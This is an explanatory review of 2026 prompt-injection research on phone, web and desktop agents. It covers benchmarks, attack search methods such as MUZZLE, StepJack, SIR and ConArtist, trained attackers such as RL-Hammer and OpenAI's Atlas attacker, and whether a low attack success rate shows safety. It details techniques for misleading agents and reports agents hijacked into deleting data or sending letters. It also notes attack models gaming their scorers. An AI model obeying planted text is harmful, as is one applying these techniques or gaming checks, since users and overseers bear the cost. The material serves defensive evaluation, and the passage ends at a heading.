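Android phones keep apps separate, so an attacker can't insert hidden text into another company's app as they could into their own website. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers five ways of putting misleading content on the screen and tests two. One is text in places where strangers can write, such as emails, messages and product reviews. The other is a fake dialog box inside an unofficial copy of an app. The paper leaves out windows drawn over other apps, which need a permission that Android doesn't grant by default; notifications, which disappear quickly and hold little text; and imitation app icons, which only affect the agent's choice of app. These are sensible priorities, but the benchmark provides no evidence about an agent that reads notifications.

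Jin and colleagues built MobileProbe, a benchmark of 83 cases in 12 apps, divided almost equally among stealing data, altering it and disrupting the user's task. They started with 117 ordinary phone tasks and kept a task for the text attacks only if the agent's usual route passed through a page where an outsider could have written something, which left 44. The resulting attack success rate covers tasks in which an attacker has an opportunity to interfere, and the rate across everything people do with a phone agent would be lower.

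Even in these cases, an agent may take a different route and never see the attack. Jin and colleagues had a security researcher choose a fixed place for each attack, as most benchmarks do, and counted how often three agents missed it. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 13.3% of the attacks, and one that combined Gemini with a smaller model missed 12.0%. GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on the phone itself, missed 22.9%. A benchmark that records these runs as safe gives the most credit to the agent that gets lost most often. A tester who logs whether the planted content appeared can correct for this:

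ASR among exposed runs = ASR among all runs / (1 − miss rate)

For example, if GUI-Owl's measured ASR were 20%, its ASR among the runs that tested it would be 20% / 0.771, or about 26%.

MobileProbe reduces misses by recording the agent's normal run and then choosing a page on its route, much as MUZZLE selects injection points for web agents. The miss rates fell to between 3.6% and 6.0%. The remaining misses occurred because an agent doesn't always repeat its route.

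The wording of the planted text mattered even more than its location. In the locations MobileProbe chose, attack templates from earlier phone benchmarks succeeded in 7% of cases against the Gemini agent and 34.5% against GUI-Owl. When MobileProbe revised its text after each failure, for up to 15 trials per case, it succeeded in 85% of cases against both. The fixed templates had made the Gemini agent look far safer than GUI-Owl. However, a fake dialog counts as a success when the agent presses "Accept", which is only the start of any damage, and the user must already have installed a doctored app.

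### Misdirected clicks

An attack can also work through layout alone. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added harmless icons to screenshots to make agents click in the wrong place. The icons contain no instructions, so a classifier that looks for injected commands would not detect them.

The procedure gives a language model a screenshot, the next step in the task and the position of the correct button. The model describes an icon that might confuse the agent being tested and suggests where to put it. A program finds the closest match in a large collection of real interface icons and adds it to the screenshot, unless it would cover the correct button or look nearly identical to it. The agent then chooses where to click. If it still clicks correctly, the procedure keeps the most promising version of the screenshot and adds to it, for up to five rounds of three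 attempts.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on 885 screenshots, counting misses (any click outside the correct button) and decoy clicks (clicks on an added icon). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model in their main comparison, missed in 22% of cases and clicked a decoy in 15%. With randomly chosen icons, it missed in only 3%. Counting decoy clicks separately is useful because clutter alone can cause misses. Random icons made GUI-Owl-7B miss in 23% of cases, but it almost never clicked the icons.

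These figures concern single clicks, so they show a weakness in one part of an agent but are weak evidence of how often a user would suffer harm. A wrong click may open a harmless menu, and the agent may notice and go back. The attacker must also be able to place an icon close to the correct button. Website owners can do this on their own pages. On a phone, drawing over someone else's app would require a permission, which is why Jin and colleagues excluded such attacks.

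### Counting attack techniques

*SoK* (2026) introduces PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how their text is constructed, regardless of where the text appears or what it is meant to make the agent do. Its six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific sub-techniques. The classes follow a simplified account of how a model processes text. They cover the text's readability, its apparent source, how strongly it is presented as an instruction, the reasons given for complying, the situation described, and the form of reply demanded.

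*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses this taxonomy to guide a search for attacks. AutoPI first tries a ready-made injection. If that fails, a language model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in this version of the taxonomy. The model then writes up to three new variants of each failed attempt, using another model's diagnosis of what went wrong. The maximum is 1 + 132 × (1 + 3) = 529 attempts per case. The search normally stops at the first success, but a tester can let it continue in order to find more techniques.

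To count the techniques that work, Damianakis and Psounis take the first successful injection from each case. They ask Claude Opus 5.5 three separate times which techniques the text contains, without revealing which attack method produced it. A technique counts if at least two of the three answers include it. Then:

Technique coverage = techniques with at least one success / 34

A hundred successes that all use one technique add only one to the top of this fraction.

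A common alternative is to convert each injection into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then average the distance between every pair. This needs no taxonomy, but an attack model rewarded for distance can exploit it. With RL-Hammer, an attack model from 2025, changes of capitalisation and irrelevant opening words raised the score while the attack stayed the same. Such edits don't change a technique label, but labels have a different weakness, because an injection that combines several techniques earns credit for all of them.

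Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI on the open model Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo. They compared it with several other methods, including PIMiner, which reuses a library of attack strategies, and Climbing the Hill, an attack model trained by rewarding successful attacks.

| Attack method | ASR | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made injection | 10% | 5 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57% | 22 of 34 |
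| Climbing the Hill | 84% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining the ready-made injection | 68% | 20 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 43% | 31 of 34 |

The adaptive methods had about the same computing budget for the attack success rate (ASR) figures, but some of the technique counts come from longer runs. Climbing the Hill succeeded in nearly twice as many cases as AutoPI's full search, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. This repetition matters to developers who train their models on successful attacks. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the ASR of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

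AutoPI's lead in coverage needs qualification because it searches with the same taxonomy used to measure its success. With 98 successes from each method, its full search covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner covered 20.4. When diversity was measured by text distance, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI on the full set of cases, but AutoPI led on the harder cases that the ready-made injection hadn't broken. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 cases and its two closest rivals broke 5, which is too few to establish a difference. AgentDojo has no screen to operate, and only 8 of the 41 cases in the second benchmark involve computer use, so it is still largely unknown how many techniques work against agents that operate a graphical interface.

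*ASPIRE* (2026) counts distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment, and found 96 in one set of experiments. In its comparison of two search methods, refining known attacks gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while exploring new attacks gave a slightly lower ASR of 40.0% but found 81. The defence that lowered ASR the most removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities.

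### Changing the environment during a test

Most benchmarks plant one piece of content and leave the rest of the environment unchanged. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the attack change many parts of the environment over several rounds. Its system, OpenART, contains 10,513 generated scenarios from 50 areas of work, with a median of 97 tool calls each. The user's task and the test for harm stay fixed. An attack program alters something the agent will encounter, runs the agent, and uses the resulting score to choose the next change. It also keeps an archive of the best attacks of different kinds to reuse parts of them.

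The program can alter eight surfaces: the agent's workspace files, written instructions, tools, connections to outside services, packaged skills, plan, short-term memory and long-term memory. The attack succeeded in 85% of cases across 15 agents and five models, including 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the same attack budget. Changes to the workspace alone succeeded in 92.5% of cases, changes to the written instructions alone in about 82%, and each of the other six surfaces in more than 50%. Using all eight together reached 94.7%, only 2.2 points more than the workspace alone. A developer who secured only the workspace because of this small gain would still have seven surfaces through which most attacks succeed. The search method mattered less, since removing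 the archive lowered the success rate by 3.9 points.

Coverage also depends on how long and complex the tests are. After the agent first read something the attack had changed, it took a median of 37 further actions before doing anything unsafe. A test of average length, with a limit of 10 or 15 steps, would have ended before then. In the simplest scenarios, changing the whole environment gave the attack only about 2 points more than changing the instructions, compared with about 17 points more in the most complex.

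These percentages don't apply to the forum example, because someone who can rewrite an agent's memory or replace its tools has far more access than a stranger who posts a comment. In addition, most of the agents in OpenART write code and run commands rather than operate a graphical interface.

### Whether a low ASR shows that an agent is safe

A developer might cite a low ASR as evidence that an agent is safe to release. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

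1. The agent has a low ASR on the benchmark.
2. The agent encountered the attack in the runs that count as safe.
3. The techniques in the benchmark are at least as effective against this agent as those a real attacker would use.
4. The benchmark includes the interfaces, channels and places through which attackers can reach the agent.
5. The benchmark includes the harms that matter to users.
6. Therefore, the agent is safe to use.

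The published score supports only premise 1. Premise 2 is the easiest to check, because the harness can log whether the planted content appeared on the screen.

Premise 3 is harder to establish. Let R_c be the share of cases in which the agent withstands the best available attack from class c. A tester who tries only the classes in a set S can report the lowest R_c in that set. The lowest R_c over all classes can't be higher than this, so leaving classes out can only make the agent look more robust. Even a broad search can overstate robustness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attack in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a particular technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

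Leaving out a place of injection undermines premise 4 in the same way. Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with pop-ups on a news site would have given a clean result and missed its weakness in chat. For premise 5, the gap between 9% on OS-Harm and 73% on OS-Blind shows how much can depend on the choice of harms, even with the same model. Without these premises, the tests support only a narrower claim, that the agent resists the tested attacks in the tested places. That is enough to check whether a new version has become worse on the same cases, but not to call the agent safe.

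The developer could reply that real attackers don't try every combination of interface, harm and technique either. They reuse what works and target the interfaces agents use most, so a benchmark that concentrates on a few common interfaces may resemble real attacks better than one that covers every combination equally. Some evidence supports this, since attack methods that seek only success do settle on a few techniques, as the method in Climbing the Hill did with claims of authority.

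Narrow testing is adequate only if the benchmark and the attackers concentrate on the same things. The available evidence suggests that they don't concentrate on the same techniques. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the usual agent benchmarks test two to four of the six classes in PIAtlas. False sources, disguised text and social pressure were far more common in people's attacks on a live defence than in curated collections of injections. This evidence doesn't show which places attackers favour, so a developer who tests only emails and web pages is guessing where attacks will come from.

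Rarely attacked surfaces can also account for most of the harm. If a share wⱼ of real attacks arrives through surface j and succeeds at rate sⱼ, the overall success rate is Σ wⱼsⱼ. Suppose 90% of attacks use a well-tested surface with a 1% success rate, and 10% use an untested one with a 50% success rate. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, and about 85% of the successful attacks come through the untested surface. The shares would also soon change, because attackers who noticed the difference would have a strong reason to switch to the untested surface.

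## Methods that search for an attack on a particular agent

Someone still has to write the planted text for a broad set of test cases, and a text that fails against an agent may succeed after a few changes. Several recent methods use an off-the-shelf language model, such as GPT-4o or Grok-4.3, to write and revise the text. The model writes a draft, the tester runs the victim agent, and in most of these methods the model reads a record of the run before writing the next draft. These methods don't train the attacking model, so any improvement has to come from its prompt.

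### Fixed attacks as a baseline

A search is only worthwhile if it finds attacks that a fixed text would miss. For desktop agents, researchers often compare search methods with the template from Liao and colleagues' benchmark. The template states the attacker's goal as an urgent order and is otherwise the same in every case. Xiong and colleagues ran it once on each of 50 forum cases. It succeeded in 16% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, compared with 4% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% against Gemini 3.5 Flash, both from May 2026.

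*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested a wider range of fixed texts. Its benchmark has 56 handwritten templates and eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. No attack succeeded in 140 runs of multi-step tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 2.6%. These results exclude one apparent failure by each model on a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment.

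The agents' instructions don't seem to explain this resistance. Saban tested Sonnet 4.6 with four system prompts, including one that told the agent to follow any notices it saw on the page, and no attack succeeded in 24 runs. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training. But when the same two models worked as coding agents and loaded handwritten malicious instruction files, the most effective attacks succeeded in 100% of runs on Sonnet 4.6 and 79% on GPT-5.4.

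In 40 of the browser runs, Saban used imitations of published attacks, written from the descriptions in the original papers. All 40 attacks failed. The failures are weak evidence about two of the imitated methods, RL-Hammer and MUZZLE, because those methods search automatically for text that works and the imitations leave out the search. Saban presents the result as a minimum for handwritten text and does not claim that the agents are secure.

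Saban also tried a simple automated search, which added random strings to the handwritten texts and allowed up to five attempts per case, but it failed in all 100 runs. The program kept a string only if it improved the score, which was 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. Every attempt scored 0, so the scores didn't show which strings were closer to working. The record of a failed run contains much more information than that score, including the pages the agent opened and often its reason for refusing.

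### MUZZLE

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to choose where to place the attack and how to word it. The tester supplies a user task, any logins the agent needs and a list of attacker goals. MUZZLE then splits the work among several language models.

MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's task without any attack planted and saves everything the agent sends to its model. One language model condenses this into a list of actions, page elements and web addresses. Another scores each element from 0 to 1 as a place to plant an attack, based on whether the agent is likely to see it, whether an ordinary user could write there and how much text would fit. MUZZLE also gives the agent each attacker goal as if it were a normal task, to find which pages and buttons it involves.

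MUZZLE then puts a placeholder in the highest-scoring place and runs the user's task again. When the placeholder appears in the model's input, MUZZLE saves that request. It can then swap the placeholder for a draft attack, send the request to the model alone and check whether the next action departs from the user's task. An attacking model keeps rewriting the draft until a version looks promising. Testing drafts this way is much quicker than running the whole agent for each one, but it tests only one step, and an agent that takes one wrong step may still recover.

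The last stage is a full run with the chosen text in place. If the attack fails, a judge model looks for the reason. If the text reached the agent's model but had no effect, MUZZLE writes new text. If the text never appeared or the page cut it short, MUZZLE moves to the next place on its list.

Syros and colleagues tested MUZZLE on copies of four web applications: a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. They report 44 "distinct attacks", which is the number of searches that succeeded, out of 100, not the number of different techniques. There were 11 combinations of user task and attacker goal, and MUZZLE ran five searches for each pairing of combination and agent it tested. BrowserUse and Agent-E, in the table below, are open-source harnesses.

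| Victim agent | Searches | Agent diverted | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in BrowserUse | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 in BrowserUse | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B in BrowserUse | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o in Agent-E | 15 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-4o often began the attack and then returned to the user's task, especially when the next step was irreversible. The other two models completed every attack that diverted them. Results also varied with the harness. On the code-hosting site, GPT-4o completed 3 of 15 attacks in BrowserUse and 7 of 15 in Agent-E, which has one component for planning and another for operating the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the browser component has started following the attacker's instructions.

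Attacks placed in comments and replies were the most effective on all three sites where the agent's task began. Any user can post comments and replies, and the agent reads them as it works. Attacks in new forum posts mostly failed because other posts soon buried them. Three of the 44 attacks crossed from one application to another. In two of these, an agent that was browsing marketplace listings logged in to the database tool and deleted a table.

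Against GPT-4o in BrowserUse, nine searches succeeded on the first full run, and revising failed attacks over further rounds raised the total to 18. All three attacks that crossed between applications needed at least one revision.

Syros and colleagues also tested the choice of place and the rewriting of text separately, with revision after failure switched off. The attacker's goal was to add a stranger to a code project. The attack worked only when MUZZLE's chosen place was combined with its rewritten text, and then in two of five runs. This is weaker evidence for the value of choosing the place than it seems, because the alternatives were very poor. One was the title of a discussion, which was too short for any of the attack texts. Another was a random page element, which the attacking agent usually couldn't edit.

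Over 30 runs, MUZZLE's texts succeeded 86.7% of the time and the fixed template from the WASP benchmark succeeded 20% of the time. But Syros and colleagues chose goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, so the 86.7% measures how reliably its attacks work once found. The chance of finding one is closer to the 44 in 100 from the main experiment. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection, and OpenAI has since replaced both GPT models.

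### StepJack

An agent may refuse a harmful instruction that it would carry out in pieces. Borealis AI's *StepJack* divides the attacker's goal into two or three steps that each look harmless alone, and spreads them across linked pages. The agent achieves the attacker's goal if it follows the links and completes every step.

A language model proposes many ways to divide the goal into steps. Other models score each proposal on whether the steps add up to the goal and whether each step looks innocent, and the first model uses their comments to try again. StepJack gives the steps in the best proposals to a separate test agent as ordinary user instructions to check whether an agent can carry them out. It then plants one version for the victim agent and runs the attack once.

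StepJack does this preparation without the victim agent, so it can't determine why the agent refuses a step, and it doesn't revise the step after a refusal. The design suits an attacker who gets only one chance and can't practise on the target. It also means a tester uses only one rollout of the victim agent per case.

Xiong and colleagues found that StepJack achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's task in 5 of 50 cases (10%) on Claude Opus 4.6, 6 (12%) on Opus 4.8 and 7 (14%) on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It was the only one of the three older methods they tested that didn't do worse on the newer models. They suggest that its scattered steps avoid defences that look for a single suspicious message. They may be right, but the apparent rise is only two cases and could easily be chance.

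*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later examined where StepJack fails. In its tests, 29% to 35% of StepJack's attacks failed at the planning stage because the method couldn't produce a usable set of steps. Of the 401 attacks it delivered to an agent built on GPT-5.4, 298 failed to cause the harmful action. The extra steps still distracted the agent from the user's work, and it completed only 55% of its user tasks, compared with 86% under a plain one-step attack.

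### How SIR learns from failed runs

MUZZLE revises its text after a failure but doesn't carry lessons from one case to the next. SIR, developed by Xiong and colleagues, keeps such lessons in a library of short written principles. Each principle describes a way to present an instruction, such as making it appear to come from a trusted source. The library starts with 11 principles written by people, seven about what the text says and four about how and where it appears.

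In one loop, a language model writes the attacks. Given the user's task and the attacker's goal, it drafts a forum comment, selects principles that suit the case, usually two to four, and rewrites the comment to apply them together. It then rewrites the comment a final time to remove obviously hostile wording and account for any principles that SIR has added since the start. The tester plants the comment and runs the agent, and scripts then check the machine's state.

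The other loop runs when an attempt fails. A language model receives a summary of about 650 tokens, containing the planted comment, the agent's first response to it, any important errors and the agent's last action. The model is asked to identify what stopped the attack, such as the agent distrusting the source or noticing that a file was sensitive. In a second step, the model proposes a new principle for getting past that obstacle. SIR removes near-duplicates, keeps the five most promising additions and makes them available for every later attempt, including those on other cases.

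Some of these lessons may be wrong, because an attempt also counts as a failure when the agent carries out the attack but doesn't finish the user's task, or when it gets lost. In such cases there may be no defence to diagnose. The model also ranks its untested proposals by how well it predicts they will work. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the library helps.

In mathematical terms, the ideal text for SIR is the one with the best chance of joint success in a single run:

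z* = the permitted text z that maximises Pr(joint success | z)

SIR tries up to 10 texts per case and stops at the first that works, so it never estimates this probability. A success shows only that the text worked once.

### SIR's results

Xiong and colleagues tested every method on the same 50 forum cases and counted joint successes. MUZZLE and SIR could each run the victim agent up to 10 times per case, while the fixed template and StepJack each had one run. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals in brackets.

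| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 16% (8–29) | 4% (1–14) | 0% (0–7) |
| MUZZLE | 14% (7–26) | 8% (3–19) | 6% (2–16) |
| StepJack | 10% (4–21) | 12% (6–24) | 14% (7–26) |
| SIR, original library only | 34% (22–48) | 10% (4–21) | 8% (3–19) |
| SIR, with learning from failure | 54% (40–67) | 24% (14–37) | 28% (18–42) |

A developer who used only the fixed template would have concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash was almost immune, even though SIR could break more than a quarter of the cases. But part of the gap may come from the number of attempts. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the fixed template would add little because the text would be the same each time. But agents vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt with the template had an independent 4% chance of success in every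 case on Opus 4.8, 10 attempts would break about 34% of cases (1 − 0.96^10), more than SIR's 24%. The true figure would probably be much lower because some cases are harder than others, but nobody measured it.

The evidence on Opus 4.6 is better. SIR broke 27 of the 50 cases, with an average of 1.2 runs for each, so at most six of them can have needed more than one run. SIR must have broken at least 21 cases, or 42%, on the first run, compared with 16% for the template.

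Because every method faced the same cases, Xiong and colleagues could also compare them case by case. On Opus 4.8, SIR succeeded in six cases where StepJack failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, each of those six cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3.1%. Correcting for nine comparisons raises this to 4.7%, just under the usual 5% threshold. All nine comparisons between SIR and the other methods fall below that threshold after correction, some by a wide margin.

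The test treats the cases as independent, but they aren't, because SIR carries lessons from one case to the next. SIR's results may therefore depend on the order of the cases, which Xiong and colleagues did not vary. The 50 cases also involve only two user tasks, setting up a browser extension and creating a shortcut for a terminal program, so the percentages may be quite different for other kinds of work.

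### How much the feedback helped

The two SIR rows in the table show the effect of learning from failure, since both versions had up to 10 attempts. Feedback added 20 percentage points on Opus 4.6, 14 on Opus 4.8 and 20 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Gemini, the rate rose from 8% without feedback to 14%, 20% and 28% over three rounds, according to the project page by Xiong and colleagues. The paper gives the same 28% for a limit of 10 attempts, so any later rounds did not raise the rate.

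These gains amount to 10, 7 and 10 extra cases. Xiong and colleagues don't report a case-by-case test, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases were lost as well as gained. For Opus 4.8, the net gain of seven could mean that feedback gained seven cases and lost none. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. If feedback instead gained nine and lost two, the chance would be 6.5%. The improvement on all three models is more persuasive than any single difference. In separate tests, the new principles also helped against models and tasks other than the ones they came from.

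SIR succeeded much more often at deleting files than at stealing data. On Opus 4.6, it succeeded in 50% of file-deletion cases and 20% of data-theft cases. The rates were 36% and 10% on Opus 4.8, and 29% and 10% on Gemini. There were only 10 data-theft cases, so those rates represent one or two successes each. Even these few successes are notable because no agent completed a confidentiality attack through the forum in the main experiment by Liao and colleagues. That experiment used a fixed template, older models and a limit of 10 steps, whereas Xiong and colleagues allowed 50.

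### ConArtist

Rong and colleagues noticed that an agent might refuse a harmful action when it seemed unrelated to the user's task, but take the same action when it seemed necessary. Their system, ConArtist, plants false information that makes the attacker's goal look like part of the user's task. It builds this deception over several steps and adjusts it based on the agent's reactions.

ConArtist uses a set of rules to choose its next step. If it has no unused false claim in place, it plants a new one. Otherwise, it adds content that relies on the existing claim, although the agent may not have read or believed that claim. If the agent shows signs of suspicion, ConArtist changes its approach, and it abandons the attempt if those signs become too strong. A language model with access to a record of earlier attempts writes the content at each step.

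ConArtist also studies the checks that agents make when something looks suspicious, which can themselves cause harm. In one database test, an agent investigating a strange record opened a table of secret keys that it had no reason to read. It then recognised the attack and refused to go further, but it had already read the keys.

ConArtist can change the planted content while the agent is working, whereas SIR must plant one comment before the run and leave it alone. One attempt by ConArtist can therefore include several rounds of adjustment. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could rarely watch a stranger's agent while it works, and they tested a version that chooses from strategies learned in advance. This version succeeded far less often when the attacker didn't know the user's exact task.

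Rong and colleagues tested ConArtist on agents that operate a screen, using 24 forum cases from the benchmark by Liao and colleagues. The cases combine 12 attacker goals with two user tasks. An attack counted as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent finished the user's task. Against Qwen3.5-Plus, ConArtist succeeded in 54.17% of cases on the first attempt and in 66.67% within three attempts (16 of 24, with a Wilson interval of about 47% to 82%).

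The result was much lower for Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 16.67% (4 of 24). Anthropic's service checked new screenshots for injections and stopped the run when it found something suspicious. Because of these stops, the agent completed only 41.67% of its user tasks. It completed none under the two simplest attacks, where the service blocked every run.

Rong and colleagues then removed parts of ConArtist to see which ones mattered. The full version succeeded in 16 of the 24 screen-based cases. It succeeded in only 3 without the rules that choose the next step, and in 7 without the ability to adapt the false claims. Removing what it had learned about the agent's security checks made little difference, with 14 successes.

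That last component seemed far more important in a larger test with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works mainly through software tools instead of a screen. Without it, ConArtist's success rate on 576 cases fell from 32.12% (185 successes) to 2.08% (12 successes). The size of this drop is puzzling because Rong and colleagues report that only 144 of the 185 successes had to get past a security check. If removing the component affected only its intended function, most of the other 41 attacks should still have worked.

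### Why MUZZLE's score varies between papers

ConArtist's 66.67% and SIR's best result of 54% don't show which method is better, because the two papers used different victim agents, cases, limits on attempts and definitions of success. Both papers also tested MUZZLE, and its scores show how much such differences can matter.

| Study | Victim agent | Attempts | MUZZLE's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
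| Xiong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, screen | 10 | 14% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, screen | 10 | 8% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash, screen | 10 | 6% |
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-Plus, screen | 3 | 37.5% |
| Rong and colleagues | Qwen3.5-Plus, tools | 3 | 17.7% |
| Rong and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5, tools | 3 | 5.6% |

MUZZLE did better in the ConArtist paper even though it had fewer attempts there, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. The definition of success explains a little of it. If Xiong and colleagues had counted every case in which MUZZLE achieved the attacker's goal, its score would have risen from 14% to 20% on Opus 4.6 and stayed at 6% on Gemini.

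The victim agent probably matters more. Rong and colleagues used the same version of MUZZLE on all their tool-based agents, and it succeeded three times as often on Qwen3.5-Plus as on Claude Haiku 5.5. The type of task also matters, since MUZZLE succeeded about twice as often on Qwen's screen-based cases as on its tool-based ones.

Neither paper ran MUZZLE in its original form, which was designed for web agents. Xiong and colleagues restricted both MUZZLE and SIR to a single forum comment in a fixed place, so they switched off MUZZLE's search for the best one. This allows a fair comparison of how well the two methods write text, but it removes one of MUZZLE's main features. They also changed how MUZZLE screens its drafts. The original inserts each draft into a real request from the agent to its model, while their version uses a general description of a desktop assistant along with the task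 and the comment. A draft that works in this simplified setting may be less suited to the real agent. Rong and colleagues kept the search for a place but replaced several other parts.

Even the ranking of the methods differs between studies. StepJack did better than MUZZLE on Opus 4.8 and Gemini in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, but worse on all four tool-based agents in the tests by Rong and colleagues. A baseline's score therefore describes one version of a method in one setting. Finding out whether SIR or ConArtist is more effective would require running both on the same agents and cases, with the same number of rollouts and the same rules about changing content during a run.

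## Trained attack models and human red-teamers

MUZZLE, SIR and ConArtist all use a language model whose weights never change, so whatever it learns about an agent has to fit in its prompt. Developers can instead train an attack model with reinforcement learning. The model writes an injection, a program runs the victim agent on it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful injections more likely. OpenAI now trains attack models this way on a large scale and reports that its latest one finds more successful attacks than people do.

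### How a model learns to attack

The reward is the score each attempt earns. In the simplest design, it is 1 if the victim agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't. Chen, Zhang and Tramer (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, add a second score that favours attacks that still let the agent complete the user's task. They acknowledge that this assumes more about the attacker. Someone who plants text may be able to detect the harmful action, but they would need to control the environment or work for the developer to know whether the user's task succeeded.

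The designer must also limit what the attack model can edit. An unrestricted model could earn rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as how the agent's search tool works. OpenAI usually fixes where the planted text will go before GPT-Red, its 2026 attack model, begins an attack. Programs and language models then check each attack and may reject it if it is too long or doesn't match the format of the tool response it replaces. A rejected attack gets no reward.

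Attack models still find shortcuts. In one of OpenAI's text exercises, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attack model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attack models. A high success rate can therefore be partly due to flaws in the scoring.

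### RL-Hammer

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that even a small model can learn to write prompt injections that work against well-defended models. Their system, RL-Hammer, trains the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 310 attacker goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use text tools. For each goal, the model writes eight injections. A program puts each one into the output of a tool, runs the target model, and checks whether the target takes the attacker's action with the right details.

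The training method compares the eight attempts with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and texts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt succeeds and seven fail, the success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them. This is the usual result against a strong target. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success (1 − 0.999^8).

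The basic method reached an ASR of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed near zero against models with defences. Practising on an easy target first didn't help, because the attack model became too specialised. Wen and colleagues therefore trained it on an easy target and a robust one at the same time, with this reward for each injection:

| Which targets the injection breaks | Reward |
|---|---|
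| Both | 1 |
| Only the robust target | α |
| Only the easy target | 1 − α |
| Neither | 0 |

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. The easy target provides a signal even when every attempt on the robust one fails. Some strategies the model discovers on the easy target also work on the robust one.

Wen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, since they did not need to preserve its other abilities. They required the model to put its injection between set markers because it sometimes produced endless text. When they tried a small extra reward for using the markers, the model learned to format its answers correctly but neglected the attack.

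On 100 new goals, the trained models had an attack success rate of 98% against GPT-4o, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. Before training, the same small model had scored 0% against all three. Newer models have replaced these targets, and none of the tests involved a screen.

RL-Hammer often settled on one opening and one closing passage that it could put around any goal. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then discard the model and reuse the template. *PISmith* (2026), which presents a competing method, criticises joint training for adding cost while still producing weak results on difficult benchmarks.

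Researchers have since used RL-Hammer to test new defences. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks an agent to open a recipe page and the planted text is an instruction to transfer $500. An ordinary Llama model and a version trained to resist injections both ignored the benchmark's fixed text. After 20 passes through the training data, RL-Hammer produced a text that worked on the ordinary model but still failed on the defended one. This is a single case from a paper that promotes the defence.

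### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that views pages, clicks and types. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack model that OpenAI trained to find injections against this agent. Before finalizing an injection, the attack model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had encountered the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attack model then revises the draft and can repeat the process several times.

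OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders and considers access to it an advantage over real attackers. If an attacker with that access finds nothing, that is more reassuring than if an outsider finds nothing. An attack it does find, however, may have been hard for outsiders to discover.

In OpenAI's main example, the attack model puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent reads the email and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI says its attack model can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the model found strategies that did not appear in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and released it to all Atlas users.

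OpenAI's attack model is the clearest published case of a trained attacker used against an agent that operates a graphical interface. However, OpenAI gave no success rate or number of attempts, and it didn't say how long its human testers worked or what they could see. Its claim about new strategies may be right, but it didn't publish enough detail to compare the attack model with people.

### How GPT-Red trains

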